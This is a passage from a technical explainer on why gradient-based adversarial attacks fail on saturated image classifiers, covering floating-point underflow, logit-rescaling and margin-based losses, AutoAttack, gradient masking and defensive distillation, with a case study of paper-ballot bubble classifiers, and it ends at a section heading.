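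Yu and Xu attribute the smaller differences to floating-point error as well, but one of their experiments makes that doubtful. They ran PGD in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic on one of the models with gaps below 10, and measured nearly the same robust accuracy each time. Going from 16 to 64 bits reduces the truncation error by a factor of about four trillion, so the attack should have become noticeably stronger if rounding had been protecting this model. Cross-entropy overestimates the model's robustness by about two points, probably because of something else, such as how the loss weights the different classes. Yu and Xu acknowledge that floating-point errors are not the only cause of failed attacks.

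They also ran a version of PGD that rescales the logits at every step to keep the gap at a chosen value. In all three formats, the attack collapsed once the gap passed a threshold, and extra precision only raised that threshold. A 64-bit attack on the level-sets model would still fail on most images, because the model's gaps are well above 744. It would succeed on the scaled two-pixel example, because the gap there is only 60 and drops to 20 during the attack.

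### Why a random start helps only sometimes

A random starting point may lie where the gradient is usable. Suppose an attack on the scaled two-pixel classifier adds uniform noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel. The second pixel still rises to 0.4. The first pixel begins to move only if the gap has by then dropped below about 17, which requires the first pixel to start below 0.59. Its starting value is uniform between 0.5 and 0.7, so the attack succeeds about 45% of the time, and with a handful of restarts it would almost certainly succeed.

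Random noise does much less on real images, which have thousands of pixels. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and weights all of magnitude m, a sign step changes the logit gap by 3,072εm. With uniform noise, most of the pixels' effects cancel, and the typical change is about 32εm, roughly a hundredth as much. If the full budget could reduce the gap by 60, a random start would typically change it by about 0.6. That can restore a nonzero gradient for an image just past an underflow threshold, but not for one far beyond it.

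Gupta and Ajanthan's results show both outcomes. They studied binarised networks, which restrict each weight to −1 or 1 to save memory and computation. Some of their networks also binarise the activations, the values passed between layers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 1 random start | PGD, 20 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
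| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% |
| VGG-16, ordinary | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% |

Attacks from twenty starting points reduced one binarised network's accuracy to nearly zero but left another's at 59.26%. Almost all of this apparent robustness was false, because the attacks succeeded on nearly every image once Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled the logits. They divide the input gradient into an error signal, which is the model's probabilities minus the correct ones, and the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. Binary weights can make the error signal vanish by pushing the logits too far apart, or scale the derivatives so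 badly that little of the signal reaches the input. Rescaling the logits fixes the vanishing error signal but cannot recover a gradient in directions where the derivatives are zero.

### Zero gradients in ballot-reading networks

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found loss gradients of exactly zero in networks that had no defence. Their classifiers decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a US paper ballot. In the attack they consider, someone who prints the ballots imperceptibly alters an empty bubble so that the machine reads it as filled. They built the models for the study rather than taking them from real voting machines.

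Even a fairly low success rate could matter here. In one of their calculations, a candidate trails by two percentage points and 12% of voters leave the race blank. The attacker prints the altered bubble on every ballot, and the machine misreads one in ten. Some ballots for the leader also count as marked twice, and if three in ten of those voters submit the ballot anyway, the trailing candidate wins by half a point. An evaluator who overestimates robust accuracy by ten points could miss such an attack.

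The images are greyscale and measure 40 by 50 pixels. The plain training set has 42,679 images of clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles. The harder set adds 423,703 artificial images, called swatches, that lie close to the border between the two classes. Mahmood and colleagues trained six kinds of model on each set, from a linear classifier with 2,001 parameters to vision transformers with more than 50 million. Every model trained on the plain set reached at least 99.9% validation accuracy on the plain bubbles.

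They then checked the gradients of three of the model types: the linear classifier, a small network with three convolutional layers, and a ResNet-20. For each model, they picked 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that it classified correctly and ran 20 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.00155. They counted a gradient as zero when every entry was exactly 0.0.

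ResNet-20 trained on the plain set had a zero gradient at the first step on all 1,000 images, while the linear classifier had a zero gradient on none. The small convolutional network had a zero gradient on all 500 filled bubbles but on none of the blank ones. On the blank bubbles, its average probability for the wrong class was about 10⁻²¹. This is so small that p_y rounded to 1, which made one of the gradient's two terms zero. The other term stayed nonzero because 32-bit numbers can represent values that small.

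When two classes are clearly separated, cross-entropy training drives the logits up without limit. Mahmood and colleagues trained both convolutional networks without weight decay, which would have limited this growth. That probably explains how the plain-set ResNet-20 became so saturated in only 20 epochs.

### Two swatches, worked through

To explain the zero gradients, Mahmood and colleagues computed the last layer of a ResNet-20 by hand for two similar-looking swatches of the filled class, A and B. Only A gives a zero gradient.

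Swatch B has logits of 18.516 and −18.059, a gap of 36.6. Their exponentials are 1.1 × 10⁸ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, and the ratio of these gives the wrong class a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A 32-bit floating-point number can easily represent a value this small, so the gradient stays nonzero.

Swatch A has logits of 49.218 and −48.582, a gap of 97.8. Their exponentials are 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²². Dividing the second by the first gives about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent because its smallest subnormal number is about 240 times smaller. The gap is also below Yu and colleagues' threshold of 103.3. Mahmood and colleagues, however, state that the division underflows, which would make the probabilities exactly 1 and 0 and the gradient exactly zero.

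Whether swatch A gives an exact zero therefore depends on how the software and hardware treat subnormal numbers. Some systems replace them with zero to save time, which lowers the threshold to a gap of about 87. Another possible cause is TF32, a shortened number format that the PyTorch library uses by default for convolutions on recent Nvidia chips. It has the same exponent range as a 32-bit number but keeps only 10 of the 23 binary digits after the leading one. If a subnormal is as small as 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, its nonzero digits are all among the 13 that TF32 drops, so it becomes zero when it enters a convolution. Even in full 32-bit arithmetic, multiplying this subnormal by a network weight smaller than about 1/500 gives zero. Mahmood and colleagues report that the zeros also occur without TF32. They did not test 64-bit numbers, in which neither swatch would underflow.

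They considered a random start as a remedy and rejected it, because the gradient can still be zero at the new point.

### What the zeros did to the measured robustness

To see how much the zero gradients affected the attacks, Mahmood and colleagues ran APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD with automatic step sizes, on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. They ran it with cross-entropy and then with a logit loss, which amounts to minus the logit gap and so cannot saturate. Each cell in the table gives robust accuracy under cross-entropy, then under the logit loss. The zero-gradient counts are from the PGD experiment.

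| Model and training set | Zero first gradients, of 1,000 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain | 0 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 13.8% / 13.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Small convolutional, plain | 500 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 58.4% | 50.0% / 0% |
| ResNet-20, plain | 1,000 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 92.1% | 100% / 50.0% | 100% / 0% |
| Small convolutional, harder | 498 | 82.5% / 82.4% | 49.8% / 0% | 49.8% / 0% | 50.0% / 0% |
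| ResNet-20, harder | 179 | 30.4% / 0% | 64.7% / 0% | 64.5% / 0% | 64.4% / 0% |

At a budget of 255/255, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so true robust accuracy is zero and any figure above zero in the last column means the attack failed. ResNet-20 trained on the harder set kept 64.4% accuracy at this budget under the cross-entropy attack, although an attack using the logit loss succeeded on every image even at 4/255, the smallest budget in the study. An evaluator who ran only the usual cross-entropy attack could have reported a very fragile model as fairly robust.

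For the small convolutional network, zero gradients explain almost every failed attack. Nearly all of the filled bubbles had zero gradients, and none of the blank ones did. At the largest budget, cross-entropy attacks succeeded on half of the images, as expected if they never changed the filled bubbles.

Plain PGD shows a similar match on the harder-set ResNet-20, where 16.6% of the images stayed correctly classified at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255 and 17.9% had a zero first gradient. Under APGD, measured robust accuracy rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so APGD must have missed adversarial examples at 16/255. Croce and Hein set APGD's first step size to twice the budget. With a large budget, that step may move the image into a region where the network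 is saturated and the gradient is zero, whereas smaller steps would have reached the decision boundary first.

All of the plain-set ResNet-20's first gradients were zero, yet at 8/255 the logit loss did no better than cross-entropy, and both left accuracy at 100%. Even at 32/255, the logit loss broke only 7.9% of the images. The linear classifier trained on the same images had no zero gradients and kept 100% accuracy at 32/255. Blank and clearly filled bubbles differ in many pixels, so a small perturbation may be too weak to turn one into the other. The zero gradients made the cross-entropy result uninformative, but it was probably right at 8/255. It was badly wrong at 64/255, where the logit loss broke half the images and cross-entropy broke none.

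One FGSM result conflicts with the count of 1,000 zero gradients. FGSM cannot move an image whose gradient is exactly zero, yet on the cross-entropy loss it lowered the same plain-set ResNet-20's accuracy to 92.4% at 32/255, 50.0% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255, almost the same as APGD with the logit loss. Mahmood and colleagues note this model as the one exception to the failure of cross-entropy attacks at the full budget. The FGSM run must have differed somehow from the PGD run in which they counted the zeros, perhaps in its starting point or its arithmetic, so the count may hold only for their particular PGD set-up.

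### Whether these were the first undefended models

Mahmood and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to observe zero gradients in classifiers without defences. Earlier examples came from defended classifiers, such as those trained with defensive distillation, a method that leaves a network with very large logits.

The claim is too broad, because Gupta and Ajanthan had reported vanishing gradients five years earlier in binarised networks, which were designed for efficiency. Among the known causes of useless gradients, they ruled out randomness and non-differentiable components, leaving vanishing or exploding gradients. Earlier, *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) had suggested that plain binarised networks might mask their gradients in two ways. The first was saturation, as the binarised version of a small convolutional network had logits about four times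 as large as the full-precision version's. The second was that binarisation makes the gradients discontinuous.

However, binarised networks are unusual, and their discontinuities can obstruct an attack even when the loss is not saturated. The ballot networks have ordinary weights and standard architectures and training, and their zero gradients come only from saturation and number formats. The claim to be first may well be correct for networks of this kind.

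## Attack losses that avoid the small gradient

The factor 1 − p_y comes from cross-entropy, but an attacker can use any function of the logits, as long as raising it tends to push the logit gap below zero. Some attack losses shrink the logits first, which keeps the factor from becoming too small. Others use differences between logits, whose gradients don't contain the factor, or aim at a chosen wrong class, which replaces the factor with a number close to 1.

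### Dividing the logits by a constant

Dividing every logit by the same positive number α leaves every prediction unchanged, because the order of the classes stays the same. The cross-entropy gradient becomes

(1/α) Σ_{i≠y} p_i^(α) ∇ₓ(z_i − z_y)

where p_i^(α) is the probability of class i computed from the divided logits. For the scaled two-pixel classifier, dividing by 100 reduces the gap from 60 to 0.6 and raises 1 − p_y from 9 × 10⁻²⁷ to 0.354. Both gradient terms survive the arithmetic, and PGD succeeds.

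Croce and Hein tested this on the neural-level-sets model, the CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients are almost entirely zero. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images. The attack was useless with undivided logits, but dividing them was enough to measure robustness much more accurately. Logit gaps in this model reach the thousands, so dividing by 1,000 brings them down to single figures.

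The same trick partly undoes defensive distillation. That defence trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, and then runs it without the division. The network compensates during training by learning to produce logits about T times larger. With T = 100, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482 on average. Dividing the logits by T again restores usable gradients. This made L-BFGS, an older attack named after its optimiser, work again, but it did not fix FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

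A fixed constant is crude because the gap differs from image to image and changes during an attack. Choosing the scale from the current gap makes more sense.

### Choosing the scale from the current gap

Suppose a classifier has two classes, A is the true one, and the gap is Δ. Multiplying the logits by u/Δ makes the rescaled gap equal to u. The factor 1 − p_y is then 1/(1 + exp(u)), and the chain rule contributes u/Δ, so the gradient is

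[u / (1 + exp(u))] · ∇ₓ(z_B − z_A) / Δ

Only the bracket depends on u. Its derivative is zero when 1 + exp(u) = u · exp(u), or equivalently u = 1 + exp(−u), which gives u ≈ 1.28.

| Rescaled gap u | u / (1 + exp(u)) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.269 |
| 1.28 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 60 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ |

Logits that are too small also weaken the gradient, but much more gradually than logits that are too large. The bracketed term shrinks in proportion to u as u falls below the optimum, but exponentially as u rises above it.

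Yu and Xu's MIFPE loss, named for minimising the impact of floating-point errors, divides the logits by the current gap before applying cross-entropy, so u is always 1 while the image is correctly classified. T-MIFPE, which Yu and colleagues introduced later, recomputes the best scale from the logits at every step. With two classes, that scale is the 1.28 derived above. Judging by the table, this refinement should matter little, because the bracket is only about 3% smaller at u = 1 than at its peak. In Yu and colleagues' tests on 30 models, robust accuracy under the two losses indeed never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

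In both losses, the gap is treated as a constant during differentiation. Otherwise the method would fail with two classes, because the rescaled gap would be 1 at every image, making the loss constant and its gradient zero.

With more than two classes, the scale of the logits also determines how much the attack concentrates on the runner-up. If there are ten classes, with the runner-up at a rescaled gap of 1 and the other eight wrong classes at 2, the runner-up gets 25% of the total weight in the gradient. If the logits were ten times larger, it would get 99.96%, and if they were a hundred times smaller, all nine wrong classes would get almost equal weight.

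### Losses built from logit differences

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss takes this concentration to its limit. As usually written for PGD, it is

CW(x, y) = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

which is minus the logit gap. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient is that of the runner-up's logit minus the true class's logit, with no factor of 1 − p_y in front. For the scaled two-pixel classifier the gradient is (−300, 400), so the sign step goes the right way.

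Carlini and Wagner settled on logit differences after comparing seven losses. Each attack targeted a wrong class and minimised the size of the perturbation plus a constant times the loss. They tested 1,000 MNIST cases. With randomly chosen target classes, one version of the attack succeeded every time when it used the logit difference, and the mean Euclidean size of the perturbation was 3.47. With cross-entropy it also succeeded every time, but the mean size was 4.35. With a loss based on the difference between two probabilities, it succeeded in only 44% of cases.

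They explain the result by following a straight line from an image to its adversarial example. Along that line the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its gradient is about as large at the start as at the end. The target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the original image. As with the scaled two-pixel classifier, no single constant c suits the whole path, and for one of the probability losses the average c was a million.

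The logit-difference attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks. The mean perturbation on MNIST rose from 1.76 to 2.2, so distillation made the network at most slightly harder to fool.

The CW loss still grows with the logits. This makes no difference to a sign step, but Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle mask even its gradient. They proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the gap by another logit difference:

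DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 12 and the next two have 7 and 2, the loss is −5/10, or −0.5. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels in both differences. Multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change it either, because the factor cancels in the ratio. For any correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

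The division also changes how strongly the attack pushes each logit relative to the others. In this example, the derivatives of DLR with respect to the true-class, runner-up and third logits are −0.05, 0.1 and −0.05, whereas those of CW are −1, 1 and 0. DLR therefore raises the runner-up twice as strongly as it lowers the true class, and it also lowers the third class. If the third logit were 6.9 instead of 2, the DLR derivatives would be about −0.004, 0.196 and −0.192. The attack would then mainly separate the two leading wrong classes and do very little to lower the true class.

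DLR cannot be used with two classes because its formula requires a third logit. No other loss that is unchanged by shifting and rescaling the logits would work either. With two logits, shift invariance means the loss can depend only on their difference, and scale invariance leaves only the sign of that difference. The loss is therefore constant on each side of the decision boundary, where its gradient is zero. The ballot classifiers have two classes, and the loss that exposed their vulnerability was a plain logit difference.

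### Aiming at a wrong class

An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true class and accepts any error. A targeted attack picks a wrong class t and raises log p_t, which lowers the cross-entropy loss computed as if t were the correct answer. The gradient is

∇ₓ log p_t = Σ_{i≠t} p_i ∇ₓ(z_t − z_i)

The weights in this sum add up to 1 − p_t, whereas those in the untargeted gradient add up to 1 − p_y. When the model is nearly certain of the true class, p_y is almost 1 and p_t is almost 0, so the targeted gradient is close to the full ∇ₓ(z_t − z_y). It shrinks only once the model becomes confident in t, when the attack has already succeeded.

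For the scaled two-pixel classifier, aiming at B gives a gradient of (−300, 400) even in 32-bit arithmetic. The probability of A rounds to 1 and that of B is negligible, but the rounding does no harm because neither weight is computed by subtracting p_A from 1.

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, tested this on a distilled network that told two MNIST digits apart. Distillation at a temperature of 30 made its logits about 15 times larger. Untargeted FGSM left most images correctly classified, while the targeted version fooled the network. With two classes, both versions would take the same step in exact arithmetic, because raising log p_B and lowering log p_A move the image in the same direction. Only rounding can make their results differ, so the experiment isolates its effect unusually well.

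Katzir and Elovici conclude that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks in general, but the evidence supports this only for untargeted attacks that use probabilities. The CW loss has no vanishing factor in an untargeted attack, and dividing the logits restores the untargeted cross-entropy gradient. They also argue that no defence can block targeted attacks without making the network untrainable, because training and targeted attacks both rely on a large gradient when the label disagrees with the prediction. But a network can be both trainable and robust, because a large gradient shows only which direction to take, and the decision boundary may still lie outside the perturbation budget.

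Targeted cross-entropy works only if the software computes it stably. The standard method subtracts the largest logit from all the logits, then computes log p_t directly from the results, as z_t minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials. Software that computes p_t first and then takes its logarithm can round p_t to zero. The gradient is then undefined, or zero if the software clips small probabilities.

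This may resolve an apparent contradiction with Carlini and Wagner, who found that the L-BFGS attack failed on distilled networks because its gradients rounded to zero, even though that attack also aims at a target class. They describe the loss in terms of the softmax output. On ordinary networks, they report that the cross-entropy gradient averages 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. Those values fit 1 − p_y, which is about one half at the boundary, much better than they fit the gradient of cross-entropy on the target class.

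The attacker also has to choose a target class. If there are ten classes, the attacker can practically try all nine wrong ones, which takes nine times as much computation as trying one. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so evaluators usually try only the few wrong classes with the largest logits and may miss an easier target.

### How the losses compare

Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 30 models. The table gives robust accuracy for five of their CIFAR-10 models under a maximum-norm budget. The last four models use variants of adversarial training. The AutoAttack column comes from RobustBench, where the combined attacks use at least 4,900 steps.

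| Model | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.60% | 60.09% | 60.04% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

On the level-sets model, every loss that avoids saturation roughly halves the measured robustness. GAMA-PGD, whose loss compares probabilities, left it at 79.69%, no better than cross-entropy. Across the other 29 models, T-MIFPE improves on cross-entropy by at most 3.8 points and usually by less than 3, so the choice of loss makes only a small difference for models like these.

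The logit losses are not reliably better than cross-entropy. CW and DLR both did worse than cross-entropy on the same 12 of the 30 models, including all five MNIST models. T-MIFPE matched or beat cross-entropy on every model except one MNIST model, where it was 0.01 points worse.

The comparison with CW also gives reason to doubt that more accurate arithmetic explains T-MIFPE's smaller gains. CW uses no exponentials, so saturation and underflow cannot spoil its gradient, yet T-MIFPE beat it on 29 of the 30 models, by up to 2.2 points. The likelier reason is that T-MIFPE keeps some weight on every wrong class, so it can move toward a class that is easier to reach than the current runner-up. Yu and colleagues themselves note that CW and DLR discard most of the logits.

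DLR did worse than CW on all 30 models, usually by a fraction of a point. Croce and Hein found DLR the safer choice on a different collection, which included many defences that later turned out to be weak. With their automatic version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with CW and 48.53% with DLR. Across all the PGD versions they tried, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. The ranking evidently depends on the models, so an evaluator who can use only one loss takes some risk with any of them.

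### When one logit's gradient dominates

On the MMA model, T-MIFPE left robust accuracy 7 points above the AutoAttack figure, so something other than saturation must have limited the attack. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes one way a logit loss can fail. The CW gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the runner-up's logit and one that lowers the true class's. If they point in different directions and one is much larger, the larger one determines the attack's direction, even if the smaller one points to an adversarial example.

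The paper's illustration has a single input, which starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −2 and 2. From 0, moving right lowers the true class's logit, and moving left raises the other logit. The true class's logit has a much larger gradient, so the attack moves right and stops at 2, where the model's answer is still correct. Moving left to −2 would have changed the answer.

Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance in a real network using the pixels where the two parts of the gradient have opposite signs. They add up the size of the combined gradient separately over the pixels where the runner-up's part is larger and those where the true class's part is larger, then divide the bigger sum by the smaller. Some defences had much higher ratios than an undefended network or one with standard adversarial training. They acknowledge that the ratio does not predict how far an evaluation overestimates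 robustness, so they also ran attacks using each part on its own.

Against standard adversarial training, raising only the runner-up's logit worked less well than using the full CW loss, as expected, because it ignores the true class's logit. It worked better against four other defences. In one example from these models, the CW loss stayed flat as the image moved in the direction that lowers the true class's logit, but rose steeply in the opposite direction. The attack could succeed by raising the true class's logit because another logit then grew faster.

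Their margin decomposition attack builds on this by following only one of the two gradients for the first part of each run, then switching to the full CW loss. It alternates between the two gradients from one restart to the next. For 6 of 17 adversarially trained defences, robust accuracy was more than 2% lower under this attack than under the best single attack they compared it with. They name label smoothing as a major cause, even though it keeps the logit gap small enough to avoid saturation.

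Croce and Hein had tested the same four defences, using two models for one of them, and their results fit this account. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their version of PGD. The targeted attack uses a version of DLR and tries all nine wrong classes.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR, untargeted | DLR, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
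| Sensible adversarial training | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral training, first model | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral training, second model | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |

Replacing cross-entropy with untargeted DLR removes much of the apparent robustness, and targeting each wrong class in turn removes another 7 to 12 points. Saturation cannot explain this further drop, because neither version of DLR contains the factor 1 − p_y. For Mądry and colleagues' model, targeting removes less than 2 additional points. A different size of the MMA model also lost 8.5 points when the attack became targeted. Part of the targeted attack's advantage may come from extra computation, since it made nine runs per image and the untargeted attack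 made five.

### Why AutoAttack mixes its attacks

No loss here is best on every model, which is the case for running several. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Automatic PGD on cross-entropy, untargeted, with one run of 100 steps.
- Automatic PGD on targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches a given wrong class by treating the decision boundary as locally flat. It also tries nine targets.
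- Square Attack, the gradient-free attack, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

For data sets with more than ten classes, the nine targets are the wrong classes with the largest logits at the original image. The targeted DLR loss divides by the largest logit minus the average of the third and fourth largest. If it divided by the largest minus the third largest, as the untargeted version does, targeting the third-ranked class would make the ratio constant. Because the loss uses the fourth largest logit, this part of AutoAttack needs at least four classes.

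Croce and Hein compared four attacks on each model and measured how far each attack fell behind the best one. The largest gap was 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted DLR. At least one of the four worked reasonably well on every model, and the attacks often succeeded on different images.

Cross-entropy stays in the set despite its bad worst case because it helps against defences that add randomness to the classifier. A logit loss can leave an image just past the decision boundary, where a small random change restores the right answer. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class, and it gave lower robust accuracy than DLR in all nine tests of randomised defences.

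Square Attack handles models for which no loss gives a useful gradient. It left the level-sets model with 47.99% accuracy, which would have been enough to show that the 79% measured with cross-entropy was too high. It mattered even more for the CIFAR-10 defence that FAB could not break at all. That classifier's output jumps as the input changes, so gradients are a poor guide to its output a short distance away, and Square Attack broke more images than any of the other three attacks.

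When Croce and Hein doubled Square Attack's query limit and gave it ten restarts, that defence's measured robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images. AutoAttack's own estimate of 18.50% was therefore also too high. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

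## Gradient masking

Saturation is one of several ways a model can defeat gradient attacks without being robust. Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, named the whole group gradient masking, applying the term to defences that produce a model without useful gradients. They gave the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Its answer can change only when a different training image becomes the closest, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It is still easy to fool, because adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of the classifier also work on the original.

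### What counts as masking

A model with masked gradients still has adversarial examples within the budget. A robust model has none, so a better gradient would not help the attacker. The original two-pixel classifier is robust at a Euclidean budget of 0.1 because no allowed change can close its logit gap.

A badly tuned attack can also fail when the gradients are good. Ten PGD steps of 0.001 move a pixel by at most 0.01, so they cannot reach a perturbation limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). More or larger steps would fix this.

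Masking can be hard to tell from bad tuning, because whether a gradient is useful depends on how the attacker uses it. PGD on cross-entropy fails against the scaled two-pixel classifier in 32-bit arithmetic but succeeds in 64-bit arithmetic. Cross-entropy attacks could make the ResNet-20 trained on the harder ballot images look fairly robust, while a logit loss broke the same network completely. In these cases masking depends on the combination of model, loss and number format, so a claim that a model masks its gradients is incomplete unless the attack is specified. The nearest-neighbour classifier is different, since no loss computed from its answers has a useful gradient.

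Gradient masking does not have to be deliberate, although Papernot and colleagues wrote about defences, and intent makes no difference to the measured robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish masking that a network learns during training from masking that necessarily follows from a defence's design. They call the second kind obfuscated gradients. They do not require intent even for this kind, because a designer can break gradient descent by accident. The ballot networks had no defence, and the cross-entropy attacks on them were just as misleading.

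### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of obfuscated gradient and a way around each.

| Kind | Cause | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A non-differentiable operation or numerical instability makes the gradient missing or wrong | Replace the operation with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic | The defence changes the image or the network at random on every run | Average the gradient over many runs |
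| Vanishing or exploding | The defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run, so the gradient passes through a very deep computation | Rewrite the input in terms of another variable, so that the attack need not differentiate through the loop |

The method for shattered gradients is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence cleans each image with a function g before classifying it, and g changes the image very little. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but treats the derivative of g as 1 when computing the gradient. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still finds adversarial examples. The forward pass has to use the real g. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on the forward pass too, the attack was many times less effective on one defence and completely ineffective on another.

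Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers presenting them claimed robustness to white-box attacks but did not prove it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9% at perturbation budgets the original papers had considered. The seventh, an MNIST defence, kept 55% accuracy. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training and did not obfuscate their gradients, but having usable gradients did not guarantee robustness. Mądry and colleagues' model kept 47% accuracy, while the other kept only 15%, at about half the perturbation budget.

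Saturation does not fit this scheme exactly. The closest category is shattered gradients, because saturation stops a sign step only when rounding or underflow removes part of the gradient, which is a form of numerical instability. Saturation also makes the gradient vanish, but Athalye and colleagues use "vanishing" for gradients that shrink through a very deep computation, while saturation comes from the softmax and the loss and affects even a single-layer classifier. Saturation that comes from ordinary training, as in the ballot networks, is masking but not obfuscation.

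### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the best-known defence that worked by saturation. The defender trains two networks, dividing the logits by a temperature T during training but not in use. The first network labels the training images with its probabilities, so an image might be labelled 80% a 7 and 15% a 1. The defender then trains the second network on these soft labels and deploys it.

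At T = 100, a two-class network needs a logit gap of 300 to give the true class a probability of 95% during training. In use, the logits are not divided by T, and the same gap puts the wrong class's probability at around 10⁻¹³⁰. This is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent, so the network's output is saturated.

The method's inventors reported that it cut their attack's success rate from about 95% to under 0.5%, and they credited the smaller gradients. Their attack changes as few pixels as possible. It repeatedly picks the pair of pixels whose change most favours a chosen wrong class and turns both fully on or off, up to a limit of 112 pixels.

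Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the explanation depends on which version of the attack its inventors ran. The published attack uses the gradients of the logits, which saturation does not shrink. The inventors told Carlini and Wagner privately that on distilled networks they had used the gradients of the softmax outputs, which do vanish.

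Carlini and Wagner offer another explanation for why the published version of the attack fails on distilled networks. The attack looks for pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of the other logits, and it treats every change in a logit as equally important. It would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit from 10 to 20 if another class's logit also rose from −40 to −20, even though that class would still have almost no chance of winning. They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger.

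Larger logits alone cannot have this effect, though. The attack ranks pixels by the product of their effect on the target class's logit and their effect on the other logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every product by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the published version fails on distilled networks, the soft labels must have changed something besides the scale of the logits.

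Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, taking the gradients of the resulting probabilities, and choosing one pixel at a time. Their selection rule takes twice the target probability's derivative and subtracts the derivatives of all ten probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the subtracted derivatives sum to zero, and the rule picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

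With T = 100, this attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distilled networks, so this difference does not prove that distillation makes networks weaker. Their later logit-difference attack needed perturbations about a quarter larger on distilled MNIST networks than on ordinary ones, so distillation may have a small real benefit.

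Papernot and colleagues had also found a way past the defence. They trained distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM did poorly with the distilled network's own gradients, but it succeeded at every temperature when they computed the perturbation on a substitute, an undistilled network trained to imitate the distilled one's answers. They hypothesised that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training images, while the substitute still has the gradients that FGSM needs.

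### One-step adversarial training

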